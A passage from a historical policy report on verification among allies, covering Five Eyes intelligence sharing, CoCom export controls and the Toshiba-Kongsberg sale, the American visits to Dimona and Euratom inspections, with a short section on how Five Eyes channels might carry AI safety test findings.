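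Embedded staff still face barriers. Corbett and Danoy (2022), in *Beyond NOFORN*, asked the United States to remove its NOFORN marking, which bars foreign nationals from seeing a document, for Five Eyes representatives who work inside American intelligence agencies. One reason for caution is the case of Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who became British intelligence's liaison officer in Washington in 1949. The CIA insisted on his recall in 1951, after two fellow spies fled to Moscow.

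The remaining safeguard is the threat of exclusion. Either party to the UKUSA agreement can end it at any time by giving notice. The United States has never done so, but it has twice cut back the intelligence it gave a smaller partner.

### Australia in 1948 and New Zealand in 1985

The first of these cut-offs followed Soviet spy scandals in Australia in 1947 and 1948. The American board responsible for communications intelligence stopped sharing with Australia until 1952, according to Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025), a repost of a 2002 NSA article. Australia created a new security service, ASIO, in 1949. By 1954 an American liaison officer was working in Melbourne, and an Australian joined the NSA the next year. The cut-off suited the problem because the United States feared leaks, which Australia could act to prevent.

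The dispute with New Zealand was over nuclear-armed ships, not leaks. In February 1985 its government, which had banned such ships from its ports, turned away the American destroyer USS *Buchanan* because it could not verify that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. The United States refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried them, since an answer about one would help an enemy work out which others were armed.

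Washington halted or reduced contacts with New Zealand at every level of government, cut off much of the intelligence it had been supplying, and suspended its defence commitment in 1986. Under the originator consent rule, Britain and Australia could not make up the loss by forwarding American reports without Washington's permission. Signals intelligence cooperation was less affected. The NSA reviewed the interests it shared with New Zealand, but its liaison officer in Melbourne continued to deal with the New Zealand agency, and New Zealand's officer stayed at the NSA. Station HYPO's account is the NSA's own history, whose author had reason to stress continuity, but its claim that both liaison posts survived is specific.

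New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships and made it law in 1987. The prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied, from the information and advice available, that it carries no nuclear weapons. The visiting country does not have to declare anything, so the United States could stay silent about whether its ships carried them. No American warship visited until 2016. The reduction in intelligence, imposed as a penalty, disadvantaged New Zealand for decades but did not change its policy.

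### Spying on allies

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its documents, many of them British. That October the German government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel protested to President Barack Obama that spying between friends was unacceptable. Obama announced in January 2014 that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security purpose. Germany asked for an agreement not to spy on each other and did not get one. In July 2014, after an investigation into suspected American informants inside its government, Germany told the CIA's senior officer in Berlin to leave. The two countries' intelligence agencies kept working together because Germany still needed American help against terrorism.

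The readable parts of the published Five Eyes agreements contain no promise by members not to spy on one another, though many people assume there is one. The 1956 revision of the UKUSA Agreement defines a "foreign" country as any except the United States and the Commonwealth, and the agreement with Canada likewise covers only the communications of other countries. Under these definitions, members have no duty to share what they collect about one another, but the definitions do not forbid collecting it. Censors have blacked out several passages, which could include a ban.

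The American and British governments eventually reached an understanding that they would not target each other's citizens, but it had exceptions. The NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), part of a draft directive that Snowden disclosed, describes policies under which either country could spy on the other's citizens unilaterally. A government that relies on the understanding cannot tell when its partner has decided that an exception applies.

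### Whether unequal partners are more reliable

*Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, a 2007 paper by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, offers an explanation of why governments share secrets despite the risk that a partner will cheat. A sender can invent intelligence, leave some out or exaggerate the quality of its sources, and a recipient can pass it to others. In trade or arms control, a cheated state can complain publicly and damage the cheater's reputation, but a public complaint about secret intelligence would reveal the secret.

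Walsh argues that states often solve the problem by accepting a hierarchy. The stronger state interprets the agreement, supervises the weaker one's agencies and punishes breaches. In return, the weaker state receives intelligence, money or protection. Both gain when sharing is valuable, cheating would do serious harm and supervision does not take too many resources. The stronger state must also show that it will not exploit its position, for example by depending on sources that its partner runs.

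The clearest case is West Germany, where the United States wanted information about Soviet forces but distrusted the people who could supply it. Former German army intelligence officers, led by Reinhard Gehlen, worked first under the US Army and then the CIA. The CIA paid for much of their work, set their priorities, attached its own staff to each department and insisted on knowing who Gehlen's employees were. Meanwhile, US Army counterintelligence secretly investigated the organisation. American control ended only after West Germany joined NATO in 1955. Britain's interests were closer to America's, and Walsh finds that the United States supervised it much more lightly, through common rules, American staff at British sites and a large American share of the costs.

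The history of the Five Eyes partly supports the theory. The United States gave Britain the fullest access, gave Canada narrower terms, and cut Australia off when it doubted Australian security. But Walsh wrote before the UKUSA texts became public, and their terms are more equal than the theory suggests. Both sides have the same rights to withhold methods, veto dealings with outsiders and leave, and the United States needed British approval before making arrangements with the Australian agency. Walsh also says that the agreement assigns each partner a region and, in one passage, that it prohibits spying on members, but the published texts confirm neither claim. American influence over Britain seems to come more from the size and budget of the American agencies than from any written authority.

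CIA officers working inside Gehlen's organisation also failed to catch Heinz Felfe, a Soviet agent who joined it in 1951, although their close supervision was meant to prevent such betrayals. Felfe rose to lead West German counter-espionage against the Soviet Union before the police arrested him in 1961. The CIA's presence may have deterred or exposed other spies.

In Walsh's theory, the stronger partner mainly supervises the weaker one, which leaves the weaker partner with little protection if the stronger one is careless. After WikiLeaks published large numbers of American military and diplomatic documents, Webb asked whether partners might now distrust Washington and share less, in a 2010 review of Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, for the CIA's journal. Snowden's disclosures three years later exposed British secrets, but they also came from the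 American side, so British vetting could not have stopped them.

### Five Eyes channels for AI

On 22 June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would transform both cyberattacks and defences within months. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they urged companies to install security updates faster, isolate or retire outdated systems and rehearse their response to a breach. The six signatories, two of them American, made no commitments about their own countries' AI programs that another member could check.

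The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, renews a 2024 agreement and recommits AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute to working together. The two governments will regularly exchange information on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. They have agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations but have not yet committed to either.

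Such channels suit information that is urgent or too dangerous to publish. Britain could warn Canada that criminals had used a particular model to break into a hospital's computers, or describe how AISI had defeated a model's safeguards in testing. The two countries already have cleared staff, secure networks and common rules for handling secrets, so they would not need to negotiate protection for each report.

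Canada cannot tell from the channels alone whether the reports it receives are complete. Britain can pass on only what it knows, and a company may not have told the British government about a failure. Canada would hear nothing whether no failure had occurred, AISI had missed one, or the British government had decided to withhold it. A good channel can also carry a wrong finding, as Arar's case shows. To judge a test result for itself, Canada would need the AI equivalent of raw traffic: the exact version of the model, the questions, the model's answers and preferably access to the model so that its own testers could repeat the work.

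Originator consent would complicate intelligence sharing. If an American company gave information to CAISI, and CAISI passed it to AISI under the usual terms, Britain could not send it to Canada until the United States agreed. If Britain and the United States both warned Canada about the same model without identifying their source, Canadian officials might treat the warnings as independent when both came from one company's report.

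The Five Eyes also have little practice in reporting on themselves. UKUSA partners share what they learn about outsiders and exclude one another's communications, but checks on AI programs would require each government to disclose failures by its own companies and officials. Among the measures in the UK-Canada partnership, staff exchanges would come closest to verifying such disclosures. A Canadian working in AISI's laboratory could watch a test and see which results went into the report, but only for models that companies had let AISI examine.

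## CoCom and allied control of exports to the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, a larger group of allies than the Five Eyes agreed to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and other Communist states. In November 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated in Paris from January 1950 until its members closed it in March 1994. By 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, it included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

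### A club without a treaty

CoCom probably never had a written founding agreement, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members had no legal duty to attend its meetings or follow its decisions. They also kept its work secret, partly because public debate at home about the embargo might have forced some European governments to leave.

Members kept three lists of controlled goods: weapons, nuclear materials, and civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes concerned the third, known as the industrial list. Governments agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on this list to Communist countries without CoCom's permission. They could sell others up to a fixed quantity, or if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

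Any member could ask for an exception, which needed unanimous approval. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet about half of all requests came from the United States, whose firms led the world in computers. American officials were also the slowest to answer other members' requests, and some European exporters suspected them of holding up the competition on purpose.

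Each government chose which sales to submit to CoCom, so it could avoid a refusal by not asking. In 1976, for example, the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). The US government refused, then changed its mind because the same equipment was available from France. Investigators found that French firms had already exported such presses without CoCom's approval. But France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected Cyril Bath's application and the company lost the sale.

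CoCom had no inspectors to settle the matter. Its secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Punishing offenders was up to each member. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to allies that sold embargoed goods, but no American government ever did so, and the threat lost its force as the aid shrank. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than all the economic and military aid it received from the United States.

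### Certificates and signatures

CoCom checked where goods went mainly through two documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. According to a declassified paper in the CIA's files, members adopted this procedure early in 1951 as the first addition to ordinary export licensing.

Suppose a Norwegian firm wanted to sell a controlled computer to a buyer in West Germany. The buyer first applied to the West German government for an import certificate, promising to bring the computer into the country and not to re-export it without official permission. West German officials validated the certificate, and the buyer sent it to the Norwegian firm, which used it to support its application for an export licence. After the computer arrived, the Norwegian government could ask for proof, in which case the buyer obtained a delivery verification from West German officials and sent it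 to Oslo through the seller.

Because a dishonest buyer could forge the certificate, the secretariat kept specimens. Yugoslavia, which was not a member, authorised only five officials to sign its certificates. According to another paper in the CIA files, CoCom held copies of their signatures and sample forms in three languages.

A buyer could also lie to get a genuine certificate, wait for the delivery verification, and then send the goods east, because the verification proved only that the goods had arrived. The exporting country remained responsible for checking the final user where necessary, particularly if the buyer was in a non-member country through which smugglers often moved goods. The exporting country could also fail to ask for the delivery verification. A glossary by the US National Academies says that CoCom countries "sometimes used" the certificate and verification procedure.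 The United States still takes part in it, according to CustomsMobile's *U.S. Import Certificate and Delivery Verification Procedure*, a copy of the current regulation.

The certificates worked between countries that were both trying to keep goods from the Soviet Union. They gave no protection when a company sold openly to the Soviet Union and lied about what it was selling, because the importing government was not a friendly one and the exporting country's officials had only the seller's description of the goods.

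### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

A Japanese company and a Norwegian one did this in the most notorious breach of the CoCom rules. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, dates the first approach to autumn 1979. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of milling machines for ship propellers. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The large trading house C. Itoh took over the deal because Wako Koeki was already under scrutiny for trading with Vietnam.

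Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. A computer could guide each machine along nine axes at once, which allowed it to cut complex curves precisely. CoCom's rules allowed exports of controllers for only two axes. The Soviet buyers asked for controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker whose computer division was losing money. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

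Both companies lied in their licence applications. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad. The model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but nobody at the ministry questioned this. Kongsberg declared a two-axis controller and delivered a nine-axis one. Customs services in both countries lacked the means to inspect such goods and relied on the firms' paperwork. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984, and employees of both companies travelled there to install them.

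The deal came to light after Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai, who reportedly threatened to expose it unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials later said they had pieced the story together from several clues, but Wicken finds the letter a more convincing explanation, partly because the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, later stated that Japan had known since 1985.

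Japan did little for a year. In December 1986 two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo with a detailed account and found their hosts evasive. Japan began a full investigation only after Weinberger raised the matter with his Japanese counterpart. Norway learned of the accusation at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Its trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's applications and found nothing wrong, because the false papers were consistent with the rules. Norway was slow to act because several earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had turned out to be unfounded, as its defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained.

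Norwegian police confirmed the American account that spring after searching the company's archives. They later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. Most could control three axes, which was a minor breach, but three orders were for more advanced equipment. At first the police charged only one man, the sales manager who had signed the applications. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in Norway, although giving false information to the ministry was.

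### How much the submarines gained

American politicians said the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. Senator Jesse Helms claimed that NATO could now hear the submarines from only 10 miles away instead of 200. A Pentagon official estimated that recovering the lost advantage would cost $25 to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years.

These claims were probably far too high. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that design improvements had halved Soviet submarine noise every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would fall to a twentieth of its starting level in about 13 years, even without foreign machines. The Oscar class, one of the quieter new types, appeared in 1981, two years before the first machine arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union for 17 years, had also told it how the US Navy tracked its submarines.

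Norwegian experts, apparently with American agreement, believed that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, as American shipyards still largely did. The machines would have let them make many more, for a fleet of about 300 submarines. It is uncertain which ships benefited. According to Wrubel, American officials came to think that the Soviet navy had used the nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers and had made its submarine propellers on four five-axis machines that Toshiba sold in 1984.

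### Sanctions and reforms

Congress was already angry about the trade deficit with Japan. Wicken argues that Pentagon officials publicised the case to defeat a proposal to relax American controls on re-exports. In June 1987 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 1 in favour of seeking compensation from Japan and Norway. The Pentagon stopped signing new contracts with Toshiba and Kongsberg, and several American politicians called for bans on their products. Holst told the *Washington Post* that sanctions and reparations were "an absolutely impossible way for allies to deal with each other".

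The Reagan administration also opposed mandatory sanctions. In a paper now in the CIA's archive, officials argued that they needed the freedom to treat each case differently, and that Japan and Norway were doing more good by reforming their own controls. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in a 1988 trade act. For three years, the act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and, with exceptions, barred the US government from buying from their parent companies.

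The case showed how little Japan and Norway had done to police their exporters. NOMOS Corporation, a consultancy that studied Japan's system for the National Academies, describes it as built on trust. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that MITI could not block exports for strategic reasons, after the ministry refused to let 19 of nearly 3,000 items go to a trade fair in China. MITI continued its controls as before, and exporters rarely objected. Norway had six licensing officials, compared with 488 in the American licensing office. The Norwegian government also owned the offending company, which had enough political influence to resist control by its own ministry.

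The United States could do little directly. It required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting American goods, a rule it now also applies to AI chips sold to friendly states. But Toshiba and Kongsberg designed and made their products outside the United States, beyond the reach of its export laws (Bown 2023). Even where the rule did apply, allies resented it because they thought it implied distrust of their own controls, according to a 1979 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

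Norway and Japan quickly reformed their export controls. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, proposed heavier penalties, planned to increase its licensing staff by about half, and began arranging for customs officers to inspect shipments. Japan gave MITI clear legal power to restrict exports for reasons of international security and made attempted violations a crime. MITI's licensing staff grew from 40 to 103 within about a year, and the ministry sent two examiners to the United States to learn how Americans screened applications. Nearly 2,200 Japanese companies set up internal compliance programs.

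### Whether looseness was a strength

CoCom's members could leave at any time, but the organization lasted 44 years. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal treaty would probably destroy it, because national parliaments would have to ratify the embargo and some members, notably France, would not acknowledge the embargo publicly. Members who disliked American pressure still found CoCom useful. Japan, for instance, could cite the control list when China or the Soviet Union asked for something Japan preferred not to sell. The steady flow of requests for exceptions suggests that many firms and governments took the rules seriously.

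CoCom missed more than a decade of illegal sales by one Norwegian company, and learned of the worst of them only when an aggrieved trader wrote in. Nobody knows how many similar sales went unreported. Many firms were willing to break the law even in the United States, which had the toughest controls. Between 1982 and early 1984, American customs officers intercepted 2,851 illegal shipments of technology worth $177 million.

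Japan could have stopped the Toshiba sale without an international inspectorate. A government engineer who compared one of the machines with its licence could have seen that it had more axes than the licence allowed. Members could have agreed to inspect their own exporters in this way without giving foreigners access to any factory, and Japan and Norway moved in that direction after 1987. CoCom's informality helped to keep it together, but also let members put off these inspections until a scandal forced them to act.

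### From Wassenaar to AUKUS

CoCom lost its target when the Cold War ended, and in 1996, 33 countries, including Russia, set up a successor called the Wassenaar Arrangement, after the Dutch town where they had negotiated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes CoCom as exclusive and largely hidden from public view. Wassenaar has a much broader membership and publishes its control lists, but its members, unlike CoCom's, cannot veto one another's sales. If a government approves an export of a sensitive civilian item after another member has refused an essentially identical one, it must tell the others, but only after the fact. All members must agree to change the lists, so Russia can block additions. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and some allies have coordinated new controls outside the arrangement.

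The United States has gone further with its closest allies. In 2021 it formed AUKUS, a defence pact with Britain and Australia, to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and share other military technology. American arms-export rules hindered this because companies needed licences for most transfers, even between the three countries. In December 2023 Congress offered Britain and Australia an exemption if the State Department found that their export controls were comparable to American ones and that they would exempt American exporters in return.

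Australia tightened its law in early 2024, making it an offence to pass controlled military technology to many foreign nationals without a permit, even inside Australia. Some Australian researchers worried that the change would hamper their work with foreign colleagues. In August 2024 the State Department found both allies' systems comparable, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It covers only approved companies and institutions, and the most sensitive technologies still need licences.

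Congress had once threatened to withdraw aid from allies with weak controls, whereas AUKUS rewarded allies for strengthening theirs. The finding also differs from an import certificate because it covers a country's whole system instead of a single shipment. As with Five Eyes vetting standards, officials can compare the written rules, but they need evidence from inspections and prosecutions to judge whether a partner enforces them.

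## Nuclear inspections of friendly states: Dimona and Euratom

CoCom's members exchanged certificates but never inspected one another's factories. Friendly governments did inspect nuclear sites, in two very different ways. American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, eight times between 1961 and 1969, through an understanding that both governments tried to keep secret. In the same decade, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) ran a permanent inspectorate that checked civilian nuclear plants in all its member states under a published treaty.

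A reactor like Dimona's turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. To use the plutonium in a bomb, a state must dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically in a heavily shielded separation plant, also called a reprocessing plant. The American teams were mainly trying to find out whether Israel had one.

### How the United States found the reactor

In 1956 Israel asked the United States for help building a natural-uranium reactor. American officials answered that a reactor able to produce plutonium would need stricter inspection than a small research model, and Israel dropped the request. It turned to France, which signed a secret agreement in 1957, and to Norway, which sold it heavy water. Israel also bought a small American research reactor, and Cohen and Burr argue in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015) that this open project helped camouflage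 the secret one.

American diplomats first heard about Dimona in the summer of 1960, from a businessman who had learned of it from an Israeli oil executive. That September the American ambassador flew past the site in a helicopter. When someone on board asked what it was, Addy Cohen, the Israeli treasury official escorting them, said it was a textile plant. Decades later he recalled making this up on the spot. Then Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, returned from Israel and reported a secret reactor project involving plutonium. When the news reached the press in December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said the reactor was for peaceful research. The State Department complained privately of a "clearly apparent lack of candor".

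By the time Washington learned of the site, builders had been at work for two years or more. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had known a year or two earlier, it might have ended the project by pressing France and Norway. An American report of 2 December 1960 correctly stated that the site would include a plutonium separation plant. But in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, Burr and Cohen (2024) report that every later estimate they could find treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s. It is still unclear why later estimates dropped the finding.

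### The first two visits

President John F. Kennedy made a visit to Dimona a condition of normal relations with Israel. Two American scientists went there on 20 May 1961, ten days before Kennedy met Ben-Gurion in New York. They reported being satisfied that their hosts had concealed nothing. The reactor was unfinished, so they could judge only Israel's stated plans for it. Their hosts also mentioned that its power might later double, which would mean much more plutonium, and the scientists attributed that possibility to cautious design.

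The second visit to Dimona, on 26 September 1962, was a tour of about 40 minutes that barely counted as an inspection. According to Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, two American scientists had come to check the small American-built reactor, and their host, Yuval Ne'eman, drove them to the Dead Sea. On the way back he remarked that they were passing Dimona and offered to call on the director. The director was out, but engineers showed them around. The Americans were unsure whether they were guests or inspectors. They could have returned the next morning, but would then have had to wait four days for another flight. Ne'eman later said that he had staged the detour to relieve the pressure for a formal visit.

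CIA officials complained that the 40-minute tour had left basic questions unanswered. The State Department nevertheless told President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt, an enemy of Israel, that it had confirmed Israel's account.

### Kennedy's letters

In January 1963, American intelligence estimated that Dimona, at full power, could make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. On 2 April, the US ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Ben-Gurion to accept visits every six months with full access. The National Security Archive's 2019 collection of the correspondence shows that for weeks Ben-Gurion responded by raising the danger from the Arab states, the memory of the Holocaust, and his wish for a security guarantee instead. He also asked whether the Americans meant to inspect Egypt, and Barbour replied that there was nothing there to see.

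In May Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about its nuclear work. Ben-Gurion offered annual visits like the earlier ones, beginning when the reactor started up. Kennedy replied with a letter asking for a visit that summer, another in June 1964, and one every six months after that. The letter reached Tel Aviv on 16 June, the day Ben-Gurion resigned. Barbour held it back, and on 5 July he delivered nearly the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol.

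Kennedy's inspection timetable was based on how reactors work. An operator doing research would replace the fuel about every two years, but one trying to produce as much plutonium suitable for weapons as possible would replace it about every six months, so annual visits could miss a whole load of fuel. The first visit had to take place before start-up because radiation would make parts of the reactor inaccessible afterwards.

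Eshkol told Barbour that a sovereign state's word should be enough, and asked whether the United States expected to inspect India too. The deputy defence minister, Shimon Peres, objected that Israel owed nothing to a country that had played no part in building Dimona. On 19 August Eshkol agreed to a visit late that year, before start-up, and said he was confident that the two governments could agree on a schedule for later visits. Ball (1963), in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, advised Kennedy that this was probably the most he could hope for at the time.

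Ball, the acting secretary of state, also suggested replying as if Eshkol had conceded the rest. Kennedy's reply passed over their differences, and American officials were soon writing about an "agreed" schedule of visits every six months, which Israel had never accepted. This avoided a rupture, but when the visits came only once a year, Washington could not complain that Israel had broken a promise.

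### What the teams could not see

Three scientists spent about 11 hours at Dimona on 18 January 1964. Their hosts told them the reactor had started up three weeks earlier, so the inspection Kennedy had wanted before start-up never took place. Israel received one team a year until 1969.

Every later team worked under similar limits. Before the 1965 visit, Washington asked for two days on site, full access, the operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, and Washington did not object. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) quotes Eshkol's view that the scientists must come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'".

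Lack of time was the most obvious handicap. The 1964 team had recommended two visits a week apart, so that members could compare notes and recheck anything odd. The 1965 team got ten and a half hours. According to the report that Brown (1965), an Atomic Energy Commission official, sent to Congress, the team could not see every building, and no team had yet looked at the workshops. With only one day for the visit, the hosts could largely decide what the team had time to see.

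The Israelis also chose the day of the visits, and the American teams of 1961, 1964, 1965, 1966 and 1967 all saw Dimona on a Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. When the 1965 team asked to begin on Friday afternoon, its escort said that too many people would still be at work. With few workers present, fewer people might say something unplanned or learn that Americans were there. Eshkol had set the date about eight weeks ahead, and Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each team.

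The ban on instruments, photographs and samples probably weakened the inspections most. In 1967 the Americans asked to take smears, wiping surfaces to collect dust for analysis. Separating plutonium tends to leave radioactive traces on clothes, floors and ducts, so a smear can reveal a plant that the visitor never enters. According to the team's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967), the Israelis refused because the original agreement ruled it out.

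Israel also excluded its foreign uranium purchases from the visits, which undermined the best check any of the teams made. In 1966 Israeli records showed that 40.96 tonnes of uranium had arrived at Dimona, and the team accounted for 40.98 tonnes, partly by counting fuel and partly from the records. But nobody would say what had become of 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina, several times what the reactor held. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) warned that Israel could run this uranium through the reactor between visits without detection.

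### What the teams reported and what Israel had built

Israel had hidden a separation plant six storeys deep beneath the Dimona site. The table lists the inspection teams' findings alongside the dates in Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*.

| Visit | What the team concluded | What Israel had done |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | A bomb would take two or three years from a decision to build one, because Israel had no separation plant | The underground plant was under construction |
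| January 1965 | No weapons program was likely at Dimona in the near term | It finished the plant that year |
| April 1966 | No evidence of weapons work, and a "bare possibility" of 3 kilograms of plutonium | It began producing weapons-grade plutonium that year |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was under construction | It assembled two or three nuclear devices about a month later |

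The scientists on the 1966 team wrote that their hosts might have deceived them, though they thought this unlikely, and urged intelligence agencies to watch the whole country for a hidden plant. In March 1967, a State Department intelligence report included a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had a separation plant at Dimona or was about to finish one. It is not known whether anyone told the scientists who went there six weeks later about this claim.

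A clean report is strong evidence against a weapons program only if the inspection would probably have found one. Suppose an official saw a 50% chance that Israel was building a bomb. If a visit had a 90% chance of exposing a weapons program, a clean report should have lowered that estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 10%, as the limits at Dimona suggest, the estimate should have fallen to about 47%. Some officials reasoned roughly this way. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, thought the scientists were badly wrong to discount Dimona's military potential. After the 1965 visit, the State Department still feared that Israel had hidden a decision to build weapons, but it agreed to postpone the next visit until after that year's Israeli election.

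### How the visits ended

By early 1969 senior Pentagon officials believed that Israel either had the bomb or soon would. Some wanted to withhold the Phantom jets Israel had bought until it gave assurances. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned that without pressure the United States would join "a conspiracy with Israel", according to Burr and Cohen (2014). President Richard Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage.

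The last team went to Dimona in July 1969 and found the restrictions too tight for a full examination. Barbour asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit but did not get one. The team members concluded that their own government would not support a real inspection, in which they could ask directly relevant questions.

On 26 September Nixon and Meir met alone, and no record of their conversation is known. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later papers that Meir promised not to test or announce a bomb, and that Nixon stopped pressing Israel. The White House then ended the visits without telling the officials who arranged them. One of those officials was still trying to schedule the next visit in June 1970. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies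 were convinced it did.

The United States and Israel remained friends, and the United States delivered the jets. But the secrecy that protected Israel from embarrassment also kept Congress and much of the American government from learning how weak the checks had been. The checks did not stop the program, or even slow it much as far as the documents show. Kennedy had wanted inspections every six months, which might have stopped or slowed it. Ben-Gurion seems to have thought so, since he would not accept them.

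### Euratom's inspectors

During the 1966 visit, the American team's host, the Israeli physicist Amos De-Shalit, suggested that Israel might accept open inspection by Euratom or NATO. He ruled out the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities worldwide, because Israelis feared that Egypt would gain access to the agency's files. The team could not tell whether he spoke for his government, and nothing came of the idea. But Euratom had most of the powers that the visitors to Dimona lacked.

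Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom with a treaty signed in Rome in March 1957. Under the treaty, anyone who runs a nuclear plant must describe its basic design to the European Commission and keep records that account for all its nuclear material. The Commission's inspectors compare these records with what they find. If a plant receives 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, ships out 90 and declares 2 as waste, it should hold 8, and inspectors can weigh and sample what is there. Measurements contain errors, so the accounts rarely balance exactly, and inspectors must judge whether a discrepancy is too large to be an accident.

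The Commission consults a member state before an inspector's first visit there, but need not do so again for that inspector's later visits. Inspectors then have access "at all times" to the places, data and people connected with the nuclear material. The host state may send officials along, provided they cause no delay. If a plant refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish companies, and in 1990 it put a German fuel maker, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months after the firm shipped uranium to the United States without declaring it.

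Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty excludes nuclear material from inspection once a state has begun processing it specially for defence. France insisted on this because it was preparing to build a bomb. The treaty did not require members to use nuclear material peacefully. Inspectors checked only that nobody diverted it from its declared use, and a government could declare a military use.

Euratom also could not track uranium beyond its borders. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, bound, according to its papers, for an Italian company. The cargo never arrived, and most people who have investigated the affair believe it went to Israel. Euratom noticed the loss months later but could not pursue the ship's owners outside its territory, and the public learned of the case only in 1977. Euratom's accounting had revealed a discrepancy, which the Dimona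 inspections never did, but too late to recover the uranium.

### Whether Europeans were inspecting themselves

Critics, above all the Soviet Union, said that Euratom amounted to Europeans inspecting themselves. The dispute delayed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. When the American and Soviet governments presented matching drafts in August 1967, they left the article on inspection blank.

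Euratom's defenders replied that its inspectors answered to the Commission and not to their own governments, and that the members had good reasons to watch one another. France was unlikely to help hide a German bomb, since Germany had invaded it three times in 70 years. Euratom's members also worried about protecting their commercial secrets. De-Shalit told the Americans in 1967 that Germany in particular disliked IAEA inspection because it meant disclosing technical details that could help competitors. The visiting team had asked him about leaving plans and detailed data in the country under inspection. This was an early form of managed access, in which agreed limits protect unrelated secrets.

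The reply works well against a single member that cheats, but less well against several members secretly building a weapon together, which was what worried Moscow. That worry had some basis, since French, Italian and West German defence ministers had discussed joint nuclear work in 1957 and 1958, until Charles de Gaulle stopped it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states make their agreements with the IAEA jointly, and in 1973 Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed one. The negotiators let Euratom keep its own inspection system but gave the IAEA the right to verify Euratom's findings, including by independent measurements. The agreement took effect in 1977. The two bodies duplicated much of each other's work, and in 1992 they agreed to share equipment and tasks so that, where possible, one inspector did a job instead of two.

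The IAEA's new rights covered only the members without nuclear weapons, and West German and Italian firms worried that inspection would burden them and not their rivals. In response to this complaint, the United States and Britain had offered in 1967 to open their civilian plants to the IAEA. France made a narrower offer, which took effect in 1981. These offers did not help detect secret bombs, because all three countries already had nuclear weapons openly.

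### The Agency for the Control of Armaments

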